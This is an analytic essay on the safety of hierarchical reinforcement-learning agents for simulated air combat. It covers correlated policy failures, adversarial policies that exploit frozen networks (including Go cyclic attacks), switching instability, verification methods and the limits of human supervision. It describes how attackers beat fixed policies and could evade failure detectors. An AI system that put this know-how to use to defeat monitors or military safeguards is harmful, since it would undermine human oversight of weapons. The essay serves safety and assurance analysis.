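Frozen policies help a supervisor because they change only when engineers deliberately release a particular set of networks, which they can test before use. If a replacement causes trouble, engineers can restore the previous version, as long as they also restore the matching commander. However, if an opponent discovered a weakness in a system like PHANG-MAN, engineers might need five weeks to train a correction, plus time to test it. A policy that kept learning after every fight might correct the weakness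 sooner, but it could also lose other skills.

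## When a low-level policy fails

Until engineers replace a faulty low-level policy, the commander can protect an aircraft from it only by choosing a different one. Suppose a jet is in a steep dive, and the attack and engage policies would both pull up too late. A good commander can still save the aircraft if the defend policy would pull up in time, but if all three would be too late, the jet crashes whichever one the commander chooses.

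### The limit on any commander

This limit is easiest to see with deterministic policies, which always give the same action in the same state. With K low-level policies, an aircraft in state s can receive only one of the actions

π₁(s), π₂(s), …, π_K(s)

In the October 2025 system, the commander can choose among at most three settings of the controls and trigger at any moment. Retraining it can change which setting it chooses but cannot add a fourth. If the low-level policies draw their actions at random, the commander still can't make an action more likely than it is under the policy that gives it the highest probability.

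Over several steps, a commander can do better than any of its policies, because switching between them produces flight paths that none would fly alone. Let Vᵢ(s) be the expected discounted reward from running policy i for the whole fight, V_C(s) the reward with the best possible commander, and V*(s) the reward with the best policy of any kind. If the same reward function applies to all of them, then

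maxᵢ Vᵢ(s) ≤ V_C(s) ≤ V*(s)

The lower bound holds because a commander can choose the same policy at every decision, so the best commander can't do worse than the best single policy. The upper bound holds because every commander is equivalent to some flat policy, and no flat policy has a value above V*(s). Both bounds assume that the commander observes the full state and can choose any option at each decision. If it observed only part of the state, it could still match whichever policy is best on average, but its observations might not be enough to identify the best policy in a particular state.

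The reward lost to the restriction depends on the states that the low-level policies handle worst. Suppose that in every state at least one policy offers an action whose value is within ε of the best action's, where value includes the reward from following the best unrestricted policy afterwards. Then the best commander that can choose again at every step loses at most ε/(1 − γ) compared with V*(s). With a discount factor of 0.995, this bound is 200ε, so an ε of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 2 points. For comparison, the October commander earns at most 5 points for a kill. To apply the bound, engineers would need an ε that holds in every state, including those that no test has reached.

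The lower bound applies to expected reward, and a commander can earn more reward while losing more aircraft. In an invented example, an aircraft that always defends never scores a kill and is lost in 10 per cent of fights. Under the October commander's reward, with 5 points deducted per loss and discounting ignored, it earns −0.5 on average. A commander that mixes the options might average 0.7 kills per fight, worth 4 points each, and lose the aircraft in 25 per cent of fights, for a total of 2.8 − 1.25 = 1.55. It earns much more reward but loses aircraft two and a half times as often.

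The bound also doesn't cover a commander produced by training. Selmonaj and colleagues found in 2023 that the commander helped small teams, but larger fights tended towards draws, with about as many wins as losses. They write that they could have expected the same result with no commander, since the teams were almost equally equipped. They suggest several causes, including that the commander observed only three opponents per aircraft. The May 2025 commander did better, winning more fights than it lost even at 15-vs-15, although most of the largest fights were draws.

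### Why the policies may fail together

Three policies might each fail in 5 per cent of the states an aircraft encounters. If their failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.0125 per cent of states (0.05³). If they all fail in the same states, the figure is 5 per cent, 400 times as high. In a five-minute fight, the aircraft would have no good option for about 0.04 seconds in the first case and 15 seconds in the second.

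If all three policies fail in the same 1 per cent of states, and the rest of their failures are independent, they fail together in about 1.007 per cent of states. That is 80 times the rate if all their failures were independent. Adding a fourth policy with the same weakness would barely reduce this shared failure rate.

Failures could also coincide less often than chance would suggest. The attack and defend policies learned different jobs, so defend may well cope where attack does not, and a commander is most useful when this is so. But the policies in the October system have a lot in common:

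- They learned in the same simulator. If the simulated F-16 recovers from a dive faster than a real one, all three F-16 policies will tend to pull up too late.
- Their rewards share the same penalties. No policy earns anything for keeping a safe height, so all of them have to learn about the ground from crashes.
- In the last level of training, they faced opponents drawn from the same six policies. A manoeuvre that none of the six ever flew may be unfamiliar to them all.
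- They observe only the nearest enemy. If a second enemy, slightly further away, is lining up a shot from behind, none of the three can respond to it.

In the last of these cases, the commander observes the two closest opponents, so it may have the information that a second enemy is about to shoot, but none of its options can use that information. The May 2025 system is better in this respect because its escape policy observes two opponents.

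In the May system, the networks for the two aircraft types share a layer, which Selmonaj and colleagues included because shared parameters can improve coordination. A fault in that layer could affect both types at once. In both systems, all aircraft of the same type use the same networks, so a weakness that an opponent finds in one F-16 is present in all of them.

Adding a policy from another research group might not remove these blind spots. Pierron and Lahire found that most studies of learned air combat simplify sensing and communication, and that many use evenly matched fights between identical aircraft.

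Engineers could measure the overlap by saving 10,000 moments from simulated fights and running each policy for a few seconds from each moment. With the figures above, all three policies would fail in about one of those moments if their failures were independent, and in about 100 if the overlap were 1 per cent. Selmonaj and colleagues do not report such a test for the October system.

### Fights unlike the training

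A policy is more likely to fail in situations that were rare or absent in its training, a problem known as distribution shift. The October system's low-level policies were trained in 1-vs-1 fights but control aircraft in fights of up to 10-vs-10. The May system's were trained in 2-vs-2 fights and are used in fights of up to 15-vs-15.

The May escape policy is the clearest evidence of difficulty. Selmonaj and colleagues tested it against their strongest fight policy and report that it evaded successfully in over 50 per cent of fights up to 3-vs-3, and less often in larger ones. They call this performance "appealing", and the test was hard because the pursuers carried more ammunition. But training fights lasted at most 300 steps, typically about 30 simulated seconds. If the same limit applied in the tests, the policy often failed to keep a small team alive for half a minute. A commander that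 chooses escape as the safe option therefore takes a considerable risk.

Escapes succeed less often in larger fights, but the published figures do not show how much of this decline, if any, comes from the policy itself getting worse. An escape counted as successful only if every aircraft on the team survived, which becomes less likely with more aircraft even if each one flies just as well. For example, if a team of three escapes intact half the time and the aircraft survive independently, each has a 79 per cent chance of surviving. A team of five such aircraft would escape intact only 31 per cent of the time.

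Win rates in larger fights look more encouraging, but they might hardly change even if crowding made every aircraft fly worse. The May fight policy won slightly more often at 5-vs-5 than at 2-vs-2 against its own previous version, and the October team still won most of its fights at 10-vs-10. The opponents in these tests flew policies from the same training programme, so the larger fights were as unfamiliar to them as to the team. Crashes, collisions and friendly kills per aircraft would be a better measure of the effect of crowding.

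Selmonaj and colleagues describe how aircraft fled under the fight policy, then write that unusual scenarios can generally be expected to "reveal sub-optimal decision-making".

### Opponents that search for weaknesses

A real opponent would look for situations that a random sample of fights might miss. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Policies* how effective this can be in simulated games between two robots. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The researchers froze a runner trained by self-play and trained a new blocker against it, using less than 3 per cent as many steps as the runner's own training. The new blocker never stood up, but lay on the ground in contorted positions and won 86 per cent of the games, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker.

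The blocker won by disrupting the runner's network. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 per cent of the time. Opponents that moved randomly or lay motionless won less than 1 per cent of games of this kind, so unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain the blocker's wins. Such opponents won 30 to 50 per cent of games in a simulated penalty shootout, so some policies cope with unfamiliar opponents much better than others.

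Freezing makes the attacker's task simpler. In an ordinary game, both players may change. Once the victim's policy π_v is fixed, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment:

T′(s, a) = T(s, a, v), with v drawn from π_v(s)

Here a is the attacker's action, v is the victim's, and T gives the next state. The attacker then faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with one learner. It has to observe how the victim acts but does not need the victim's weights. A two-level system is just as vulnerable, because a frozen commander and its frozen policies together form one fixed opponent.

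The attacker needs practice, though. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million steps, and an opposing air force could do that only with a copy of the software or a close imitation. Air combat may also offer fewer ways to confuse a network. In the robot games, attacks were much less effective when the victim received 15 numbers about its opponent's joints than when it received 24, although the robots also differed in other ways. The fight policy in the May system receives nine numbers about its opponent.

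An opponent can also win by exploiting a tactical weakness in a policy that is working as trained. Selmonaj and colleagues found that, in one set of tests, most of the fight policy's remaining losses occurred when two aircraft flew at each other and fired at the same time, with equal chances of success. An opponent that sought such head-on passes, as Falco did in the AlphaDogfight Trials, could bring its chances closer to even in a fight it would otherwise lose.

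An attacker can also use the commander to choose which policy to fight. For example, the May commander's training bonus favoured escape when an opponent had a good firing position behind a jet. An opponent who knew of a flaw in the escape policy could take up that position and wait for the commander to switch to it, even though another policy might have handled the situation well.

### What defences had achieved by 2026

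The most thorough tests of defences have come from the game of Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, a 2022 paper, introduced a "cyclic" attack, in which the attacker lets the program form a ring around some stones and then captures the ring. The attack beat KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers learned to use the attack without a computer and beat several programs.

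In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training a new attacker against each defended program. They measured search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before a move.

| Defence | New attacker's wins | Visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on hand-made examples of the attack | 91% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 81% | 512 |
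| A different network design, the vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games against the program with nine rounds of retraining won only 4 per cent when that program searched 4,096 positions. Another attacker still won 42 per cent at 65,536 positions. Low-level air-combat policies choose their actions without search, so they lack this protection. Selmonaj and colleagues hope to use search in training the commander, but the commander could choose only among the same options.

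The Go results are also evidence that systems built by different teams can fail in the same way. The cyclic attack worked against at least six programs, and Tseng and colleagues found the same weakness in a vision transformer they had trained from scratch. They suspect that the common cause is self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that play as it does. The October policies also trained by self-play before moving on to a league. *ResTNet*, a 2024 paper, reports that a network combining convolutional and transformer layers significantly reduced a cyclic attacker's success rate, which had averaged 70 per cent, but did not eliminate it.

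League play has not solved the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test in the fighting game Street Fighter. Researchers froze the best policies from several training methods and trained an "exploiter" against each. The exploiter won about 94 per cent of its fights against the league-trained policy. Most methods that trained policies against other learners did better than training against the game's built-in opponent, but all had difficulty producing a policy that was hard to exploit.

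Policies are harder still to defend in fights between teams. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that simple retraining does not protect well against attacks through agents that belong to neither side. A defence based on game theory can work, but only in a zero-sum game with one attacker and one victim, and only if the defender already knows about the attacker. A 3-vs-3 dogfight does not meet those conditions.

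*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent rewarded for exposing its teammates' weaknesses may simply sabotage the task. In air combat, a test aircraft might learn to fly into its teammates' line of fire. The paper's method avoids this by requiring each agent to play in a way that would be best with some possible partner, so the failures it finds are more likely to matter in practice.

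Engineers can use the same search methods as an attacker and can start before the system enters service. Gleave and colleagues needed about eight hours on four processor cores to train an adversary, whereas an October low-level policy takes up to 100 hours on 32 cores. If air combat proved similar, training hundreds of adversaries against each frozen policy would be feasible. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents a faster method, MADRID, which searches for varied situations in which a policy fails, without training an adversary.

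These tests can prove that a weakness exists but not that none remain. An adversary that wins 86 per cent of its fights shows that the policy's worst case is at least that bad, but even if ten adversaries fail, an eleventh may succeed. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, but the attacker could then adapt to the defended program, which stayed the same. One remedy they suggest is to keep updating the program as opponents look for exploits. That would mean giving up frozen policies, whose test results stay valid because the policies don't change.

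### Whether the commander could detect a failure

The commander avoids some failures because choices that led to lost aircraft in training earned it less reward. Its training did not include failures that first appear later, so it would have to detect those from its inputs.

The October commander's published inputs do not include the option it chose last, how long that option has been running or whether it is working, and the published network design has no memory of earlier decisions. If the attack policy keeps missing from the same position, the commander will keep choosing it with the same probability. The May commander has a recurrent unit, so it could in principle detect that a jet ordered to fight is getting further from its target. But it would have to learn that this pattern signals a fault, which is unlikely if the pattern was rare in training.

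Engineers could usefully add a measure of progress. For each option, they could record how distance and angles normally change over the next few seconds, then give the commander the difference between the expected and actual changes. This could reveal an attack policy that flies away from its target, but only after something had started to go wrong.

The low-level network's internal activity might give an earlier warning. Gleave and colleagues recorded 128 internal values from each victim's network while it played a normal opponent, and fitted a statistical model to them. The adversary produced the least likely activity under this model. But in one of the sumo games, other normal opponents produced activity about as unlikely as a randomly moving opponent did. A detector based on this measure would therefore raise false alarms whenever a competent opponent flew in an unfamiliar style.

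The October commander makes a decision every 0.15 seconds, so a detector that is wrong 1 per cent of the time would raise a false alarm about every 15 seconds for each jet. Requiring several warnings in a row would reduce false alarms if the errors did not come in clusters, but it would also delay the response. An attacker who could train against the whole system, including the detector, might also learn to win without triggering an alarm.

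The commander would also need a way to respond to the alarm. Engineers could retrain the commander on simulated failures, or add a rule that makes it drop any policy that triggers the alarm. Either approach can help if another policy flies well in that situation. If all three are failing, even a perfect detector leaves the commander with no better choice, and something other than these policies, such as a runtime monitor, has to take over.

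## When sound policies are combined

A commander can lose an aircraft even when each of its low-level policies would have flown that aircraft safely if used alone. Switching between policies produces new flight paths, and some of these may end in a crash. In a team, one jet can also get in another's way while both fly as trained.

### Switching near the ground

Pope and colleagues considered this risk when they designed PHANG-MAN. Its three low-level policies had each learned to stay above the minimum altitude of 1,000 feet, because their rewards included a penalty for flying low. The team put the same penalty in the policy selector's reward, so that the selector would not learn "risky switching combinations" that bring the aircraft too low. At a height of h feet, the penalty is

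4 × [1 − 1/(1 + exp(−(h − 1300)/20))]

This is almost 0 at 1,400 feet, 2 at 1,300 feet and almost 4 at 1,200 feet. A jet descending at 400 feet per second falls from 1,400 feet to the minimum altitude in one second, during which the selector makes ten choices.

Suppose a jet is upside down and descending. One policy would recover by rolling left and another by rolling right, and either would level the wings in time. If the selector alternates between them every tenth of a second, the jet rocks from side to side, stays upside down and keeps descending.

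Pope and colleagues mention the risk to explain a design choice. They report no crash caused by switching, and their results do not reveal one. Each of the thirteen versions of PHANG-MAN flew 300 simulated evaluation fights and lost between 0 and 7 by breaking the altitude limit, a total of 30 in 3,900. In the 2,600 fights against a single shooter policy, the hierarchical agents broke the limit 29 times and the shooters 51 times. Agent 1, which switched between two policies, also served as an opponent in 1,300 fights and broke the limit in 35 of them, or 2.7 per cent, compared with 2.0 per cent for the shooters. These differences probably depend more on who was chasing whom than on switching, since an aircraft under pressure is more likely to dive.

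The evaluation also can't show whether the selector's altitude penalty helped. Agent 10's selector had no such penalty, and the agent lost 3 of its 300 fights by crashing into the ground. Agents 11a and 11b used the same low-level policies with the penalty and lost 0 and 3 fights this way. Three crashes in 300 fights are compatible with a true rate of about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent, so a penalty that halved the crash rate could easily have gone unnoticed. The selectors' rewards also differed in a second term.

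A more direct test would start the jet in hundreds of dives near the minimum altitude. Engineers could run each one with each policy alone, then with the selector, and then with a policy chosen at random every tenth of a second. If the jet crashed in dives from which it recovers under every policy alone, that would be evidence that switching caused the crashes.

### Two stable controllers that fail together

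A small mathematical example proves that switching alone can cause a failure. Two numbers, x₁ and x₂, describe how far a system is from rest, and both are zero when it is at rest. Two controllers can run the system. With x₁′ and x₂′ for the rates of change, they are

Controller 1: x₁′ = −0.1·x₁ + x₂ and x₂′ = −10·x₁ − 0.1·x₂

Controller 2: x₁′ = −0.1·x₁ + 10·x₂ and x₂′ = −x₁ − 0.1·x₂

On a graph, the point (x₁, x₂) spirals clockwise towards zero under either controller alone, getting 18 per cent closer with each full turn. The spiral is tall and narrow under controller 1 and low and wide under controller 2.

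Now suppose a switching rule uses controller 1 whenever x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs, and controller 2 otherwise. The system starts at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and x₂ immediately becomes negative, so controller 1 runs. Under controller 1, the quantity 10x₁² + x₂² starts at 10 and shrinks in proportion to exp(−0.2t). After a quarter of a turn, which takes about 0.5 time units, it has fallen to 9.05. x₁ is then zero, so x₂² is 9.05 and x₂ is −3.01. The system is now about three times as far from rest as when it started.

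Controller 2 then moves the point along its wide ellipse to x₁ = −9.05, which triples the distance again. The distance also triples in each of the next two quarter turns.

| How the system is run | Distance from rest after one turn, starting from 1 |
|---|---|
| Either controller alone | 0.82 |
| Controller 1 where the signs differ, controller 2 elsewhere | 82 |
| Controller 2 where the signs differ, controller 1 elsewhere | 0.008 |

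Each ellipse carries the point outwards for part of the turn and back inwards for the rest. Under the harmful rule the point follows only the outward parts, while the opposite rule keeps it on the inward parts and brings the system to rest far sooner than either controller could alone. A commander can outperform its best low-level policy for a similar reason, and training should steer it towards the helpful kind of switching in situations it meets often. Training gives little protection against the harmful kind in situations the commander rarely met, and testing the policies one at a time would not reveal the problem.

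The example shows that stable parts do not guarantee a stable combination. It does not show how likely such a failure is in air combat, because an aircraft controlled by a neural network is far more complicated than these equations.

*Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) introduced multiple Lyapunov functions, a tool for proving that a particular combination of controllers is stable. An engineer gives each controller its own measure of distance from rest, which must shrink while that controller runs, and checks that the measure is no larger each time the controller takes over than it was the time before. In the example, the measure for controller 1, 10x₁² + x₂², is 10 when that controller first takes over and 819 the next time, so the check fails after half a turn.

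Nobody has published such measures for the air-combat networks. Engineers could still record the jet's height and rate of descent each time a given policy takes over. If the jet is repeatedly lower and descending faster than it was the last time that policy took over, the switching may be doing harm.

### Holding each option for longer

Slower switching also removes the instability. Running either controller for a time t multiplies the distance from rest by at most √10·exp(−0.1t). This factor falls below 1 after about 11.5 time units, so the system always settles if each controller runs for longer than that before the next switch. The threshold is almost exact, since alternating every 11.42 time units can still increase the distance by 1.8 per cent every two switches.

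Control engineers call this minimum holding time the dwell time. *Adaptive Control* (2024), a textbook, reports that every finite set of stable linear systems has one and that engineers can readily compute a value that works. A fighter jet flown by neural networks is not linear, and the proofs that exist for some non-linear systems need mathematical knowledge of each controller that nobody has for these policies. Engineers would have to choose a holding time by experiment, which gives a success rate rather than a guarantee.

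A holding time is easy to add to a two-level agent because engineers only have to block the commander's new choices until the time is up. The October 2025 commander can switch after 0.15 seconds and PHANG-MAN's selector after 0.1 seconds, so the holding time could be longer in both. A single policy has no explicit switches to delay, although engineers can limit how fast its control outputs change.

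Having to hold each policy for a minimum time slows the commander's reactions. In the example, the holding time of 11.5 time units is nearly six full turns. The more agile aircraft in the May 2025 system of Selmonaj and colleagues needs at least 72 seconds to fly one circle, so a holding time in the same proportion would be about seven minutes, longer than any of the fights. Controllers that settle faster need shorter holding times. With damping ten times as strong, the example would need only about 1.2 time units.

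Even a one-second hold could matter in a dogfight. Two of those aircraft flying head-on at full speed get about 930 metres closer in a second, nearly half the range of their cannons. When Pope and colleagues trained PHANG-MAN's shooters, fights usually ended soon after the first hit, sometimes within a single step.

A more flexible rule sets a minimum only for the average time between switches. *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) explains that some switches can then follow each other quickly, if this is rare enough. The commander could save quick switches for emergencies, such as an opponent appearing behind the jet. The same paper shows that a switched system can remain stable even if it spends more time in unstable subsystems than in stable ones, so a commander might be able to use a flawed policy safely under the right conditions.

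However, stability describes only long-run behavior. In the example, each extra quick switch can multiply the distance from rest by up to about 3, and three in a row by up to about 32, before the system settles again. For a jet 500 feet above its minimum altitude, such a temporary deviation may be fatal. A holding time therefore doesn't replace a monitor that checks the altitude.

Designers could instead subtract a small amount from the commander's reward for every switch. This would probably reduce rapid switching without forbidding it in an emergency. The October commander would first need its previous choice as an input, because whether a new choice counts as a switch depends on the previous one.

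### Conditions for a safe handoff

A single handoff can also go wrong. A policy may dive steeply because it is about to pull up hard. If the commander switches to another policy just before the pull-up, the new policy starts in a dive that it would never have entered and that may have been rare in its training. Each policy therefore has to end in a state from which the next can safely start.

*Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) turned this requirement into a proof method called compositional verification. Its simulated agent had to cross a labyrinth with lava in some rooms. Each low-level policy had a set of entry states, a set of exit states and a time limit. From every entry state, the policy must reach an exit state within the time limit with a probability of at least p. The exit states of one policy must also lie either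 entirely inside or entirely outside another's entry states, so that it is always clear which policies can take over.

Under these conditions, Neary and colleagues prove that the whole system succeeds at least as often as a simple model built from the values of p predicts. For n policies in a fixed order, this gives

P(success) ≥ p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

The formula doesn't assume that failures are independent, because each value of p holds from every entry state, whatever the previous policies did.

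If each policy reaches a safe handoff at least 98 per cent of the time, a sequence of 5 handoffs succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time, and a sequence of 30 at least 54.5 per cent. The October commander would make 30 handoffs in about 12 seconds if it drew its options at random in the published proportions. To guarantee that all 30 handoffs succeed 95 per cent of the time, each policy would have to succeed at least 99.83 per cent of the time. Multiplying the success rates gives a minimum, so actual performance may be much better, but a supervisor can rely only on the minimum.

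An average success rate is not enough for this proof. Two policies may each succeed in 98 per cent of their test situations, but the pair will always fail if the first always hands over in a situation from which the second cannot recover. Multiplying the two averages would wrongly suggest a success rate of about 96 per cent.

In practice, Neary and colleagues also had to use averages. They estimated each p from 300 simulated runs that began in randomly chosen entry states, and they acknowledge that this only roughly estimates the true minimum. They suggest using Hoeffding's inequality to allow for chance, which with 300 runs means subtracting about 7 percentage points for 95 per cent confidence. A measured 98 per cent then supports a claim of only 91 per cent, and the figure for five handoffs drops from 90 to about 62 per cent. These lower figures still apply only to entry states drawn in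 the same way as in the tests.

In the labyrinth, the model's predictions closely matched the measured success rates. The method also identified one lava-room policy as the weak part of the system. The plan needed that policy to succeed 97 per cent of the time, but it reached only 88 per cent, however long it trained. The software then switched to a longer route around the lava, trained the policies for that route, and passed its overall target of 95 per cent. Air-combat engineers could use the same kind of information to decide which policy to retrain.

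Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023) extended the proof to agents that observe only part of their surroundings in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*. They also reused trained policies in a new labyrinth and correctly predicted, before running the combination there, that it would meet its target. In air combat, this could reduce the testing needed after engineers replace a policy. They would have to test the new policy from its entry states, but the results for the other policies would still hold if the entry and exit conditions stayed the same.

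### Why a dogfight is harder than a labyrinth

The October system does not meet these conditions. Its options normally end after at most fifteen steps, wherever the aircraft is, whereas in the labyrinth a policy that runs out of time before reaching an exit has failed. Any option may also start in any state, so the proof would need a value of p that holds everywhere, including with an opponent directly behind and in range. No policy has a high chance of success there, so p would be close to zero and the product of such values would give no useful guarantee.

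A deeper problem is that the proof assumes the environment, including the opponent, responds to each action with fixed probabilities. A value of p measured against one opponent may be too high against another, particularly one that has learned where a policy is weak and forces handoffs there.

Delgrange and colleagues, who studied the agent that crosses rooms with moving obstacles, estimate how often the agent enters a room in each state and bound the average error over those entrances. They first make these estimates under a planner that chooses at random. Their guarantees are "probably approximately correct", meaning the error stays within a stated margin with a stated level of confidence. Because the error is averaged, a policy need not succeed from every entry state, and rare bad entrances count for less. In a dogfight, however, the opponent helps determine which entrances are rare.

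Avoiding the ground is a more promising use of the method than winning the fight, because the opponent has less influence over it. A simple entry condition for a dive is

h ≥ 1000 + v·t + v²/(2a)

In this formula, h is the height in feet, v is the rate of descent in feet per second, t is the delay in seconds before the pull-up begins, and a is the upward acceleration during the pull-up. With v = 500, t = 0.5 and an acceleration of 4 g, or about 129 feet per second squared, the jet needs a height of at least 2,220 feet. PHANG-MAN's altitude penalty begins about 800 feet below that, although a policy can learn to pull up earlier to avoid the penalty.

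A mask could block handoffs below this height, except to a policy that engineers have tested for recovery from such dives. When the mask blocked a handoff, the current policy would keep control, so it would also have to be able to finish its own dive safely. If the handoff went to a simple backup manoeuvre instead of a policy, the handoff condition would amount to the safe set that a runtime monitor uses.

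### Jets that choose separately

In a team, the software runs the commander once for each jet. The May commander receives the positions of the jet's two nearest friendly aircraft, their distances and some angles. It does not receive the options chosen for those aircraft or the opponents they are targeting. Two jets flying close together will often have the same nearest opponent. The commander chooses the nearest opponent most often, so both jets may attack it and leave another opponent free.

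In training, the critic has information about the whole team, so the commander can learn habits that usually fit together. During a fight, though, the jets have no way to agree on who does what. In their 2023 paper, Selmonaj and colleagues planned to add a dedicated communication mechanism, but neither the May system nor the October system has one.

A single network that controls the whole team could coordinate the jets' choices, and Selmonaj and colleagues tested this in the May system. The best joint version won 60.6 per cent of its 3-vs-3 fights, against 63.7 per cent for the best version that chose separately for each jet. This difference could be due to chance, but the joint version also works only for a fixed number of aircraft, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer it.

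Engineers could also coordinate the jets with a rule outside the network. The May commander names a target for each fighting jet, so software could allow at most two jets to attack the same opponent and give the others their second choice. Engineers could guarantee that the commander's orders follow this rule. The rule couldn't apply to the October commander, which doesn't choose targets.

As a team grows, it soon becomes impossible to test every combination of orders. With three choices for each jet, a team of three has 27 combinations and a team of fifteen has more than 14 million, not counting the different positions the aircraft could be in.

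### Friendly fire

The May commander's reward includes 1 point for a kill, −1 for the loss of a jet and −2 for leaving the map. Selmonaj and colleagues state that they omitted the penalty for shooting down a friend. In their overview, they say that the commander trained on the combined rewards of both levels, which might restore the penalty, but their formula for the commander's total reward does not include it. By that formula, the commander gets no specific penalty for sending a jet where it is likely to hit a friend, though it may lose a point if the friend is shot down and that counts as the loss of a jet.

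The fight policy loses 2 points for shooting down a friend, but it gains between 1 and 2 points for a kill. For the most valuable kills, a shot has an expected reward of zero when it is as likely to destroy the friend as the opponent. This calculation ignores any later effect on the fight, but it shows how much risk to friends the reward allows.

Penalising the victim as well reduced friendly fire but led to more draws. In the researchers' 2-vs-2 fights, events of every kind became slightly less frequent, including kills of opponents and losses to them. The aircraft may have fought less without aiming more carefully, which would explain both changes. Friendly kills per shot would have been a better measure of care.

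The added penalty also falls on the wrong aircraft. Each jet learns mainly from the rewards that follow its own actions, so penalising the victim teaches jets to keep out of the way more than to hold their fire. A larger penalty for the shooter would discourage the shot more directly, though it might produce just as many draws.

Selmonaj and colleagues also tried sharing rewards, adding half of each teammate's reward to a jet's own. This gave the worst results of the three rewards they tested. The more agile aircraft type earned more reward than before, and the other type earned less. The researchers suspect a credit assignment problem, in which a jet that gains from its partner's success has less reason to learn to fight well itself.

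Larger teams add a risk that the 2-vs-2 tests could not reveal. The fight policy observes only the nearest friend, which in 2-vs-2 is the only friend. With three jets on a side, the nearest friend may be alongside while the other is ahead in the line of fire, where the policy does not observe it. The commander observes both friends but has no command to make a jet hold its fire.

The published results for the commander also leave out jets shot down by their own team, because they count only wins, losses and draws. A team that shoots down two of its own three jets still wins if the third destroys every opponent.

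### Larger teams

The two-dimensional systems do worse in large fights than in small ones, but the cause is hard to identify. Selmonaj and colleagues suggest that the 2023 commander's larger fights ended in draws because it observed too few opponents, opponents could suddenly switch from fighting to escaping, and one side sometimes had more of the stronger aircraft type.

The May experiments cast doubt on the first explanation, because observing three opponents instead of two made commanders worse even in 3-vs-3 fights, where three opponents were the entire enemy team. A wider view may still help in larger fights, which that comparison did not cover. The uneven mix of aircraft is also a weak explanation. The software assigns types to both sides at random, which makes individual fights less predictable but should favour neither team over 1,000 fights.

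The May commander won more than half of its fights from 2-vs-2 to 5-vs-5, but draws became more common as the teams grew. At 10-vs-10 and 15-vs-15, most fights ended in draws, even though Selmonaj and colleagues raised the time limit from 500 to 1,000 steps.

Larger teams can draw more often without coordinating any worse. A fight counts as a draw if each side has at least one aircraft left at the end, and Selmonaj and colleagues point out that this is more likely with more aircraft. For example, if every aircraft independently had a 10 per cent chance of surviving, about 4 per cent of 2-vs-2 fights would end in a draw, compared with 63 per cent of 15-vs-15 fights. The number of opponents destroyed per aircraft lost would be easier to compare across team sizes.

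The tests with unequal teams are more encouraging. When two jets faced four opponents, or three faced five, wins, losses and draws were roughly balanced. However, the opponents had no commander, and results also depended on how they behaved. In 3-vs-3 fights against opponents that only fought, the commander won close to 50 per cent of the time and lost more often than usual. Against opponents that only tried to escape, it rarely lost, but more fights ended in draws.

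Larger teams may also cause more switching. In the published training procedure for the May system, an important event anywhere in the fight, such as the loss of an aircraft, ends every jet's current option. If each aircraft had a 2 per cent chance of causing such an event in each 0.1-second step, the commander would choose again about every 0.6 seconds in a 3-vs-3 fight and every 0.2 seconds in a 15-vs-15 fight. It might often choose the same option again, but each new choice could cause a handoff, even for jets far from the event. Engineers could avoid this by letting an event interrupt only the jets near it.

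## Where a human can step in

A person could supervise a commander and its low-level policies in four ways. Before any flight, they could approve the low-level policies and the commander. Before a mission, they could set masks and goals. During a fight, they could choose the options themselves, or let the commander choose while they watched, ready to stop it.

| Role | What the person must know | Time to act |
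|---|---|---|
| Approving the policies | How the networks behaved in tests, separately and together, and how the tests differ from the planned use | Days or weeks |
| Setting masks and goals | The mission, who else is in the area and what each mask really prevents | Minutes or hours |
| Choosing the options | Where the nearby aircraft are and what each policy would do from there | Seconds |
| Watching with a veto | The same, and what the system is about to do wrong | Often less than a second |

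The Swiss group has also put people into its simulation in a different role, as pilots. Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, connect their agents to VR-Forces, a simulator that defence organisations use. People fly their own simulated aircraft from a cockpit with a joystick, with or against the agents, while the software commander still picks the options for the agents' jets. The link sends VR-Forces either the jet's new state or its control action, and the paper describes no message that carries the chosen option. A person in the cockpit would therefore have to guess the option from the jet's movements. The paper says the group strives to keep agents "supportive rather than autonomous in life-critical scenarios", but it gives the human player no way to overrule an agent.

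### Too many choices to approve

PHANG-MAN makes ten choices and takes fifty low-level actions a second, so a five-minute fight could involve 3,000 choices and 15,000 actions. A person who spent two seconds on each would need 100 minutes to approve the choices and more than eight hours to approve the actions.

The May 2025 system is slower. It makes about one choice a second for each aircraft, and chooses sooner after certain events, so three jets that survive a 50-second fight need at least 150 choices. The October 2025 system of Selmonaj and colleagues may need 2,000 choices per jet in five minutes, if its options last 0.15 seconds. They are also building a version that trains inside VR-Forces at about ten iterations a second. If each iteration covered a tenth of a simulated second and an option could still run for fifteen iterations, the option would last 1.5 seconds at most, which is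 still too short for one person to approve the choices for three jets.

The software could require a person's approval only when the commander policy would change a jet's option. If the person needs five seconds to look at the situation and answer, and three requests arrive at once, the last jet waits 15 seconds. In that time, two of the faster aircraft in the May system, flying head-on at full speed, would get almost 14 kilometres closer. The answer would probably concern a situation that no longer existed.

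### Approving the policies and setting limits

The person who approves the networks has the most time. Freezing helps them because the networks that fly are the ones they approved, but it is hard to judge how much the tests prove. Pope and colleagues selected their best agents with a benchmark of 125 simulated fights, 25 against each of five opponents. An agent that broke no rule in any of those fights could still have a true violation rate of up to about 2.4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

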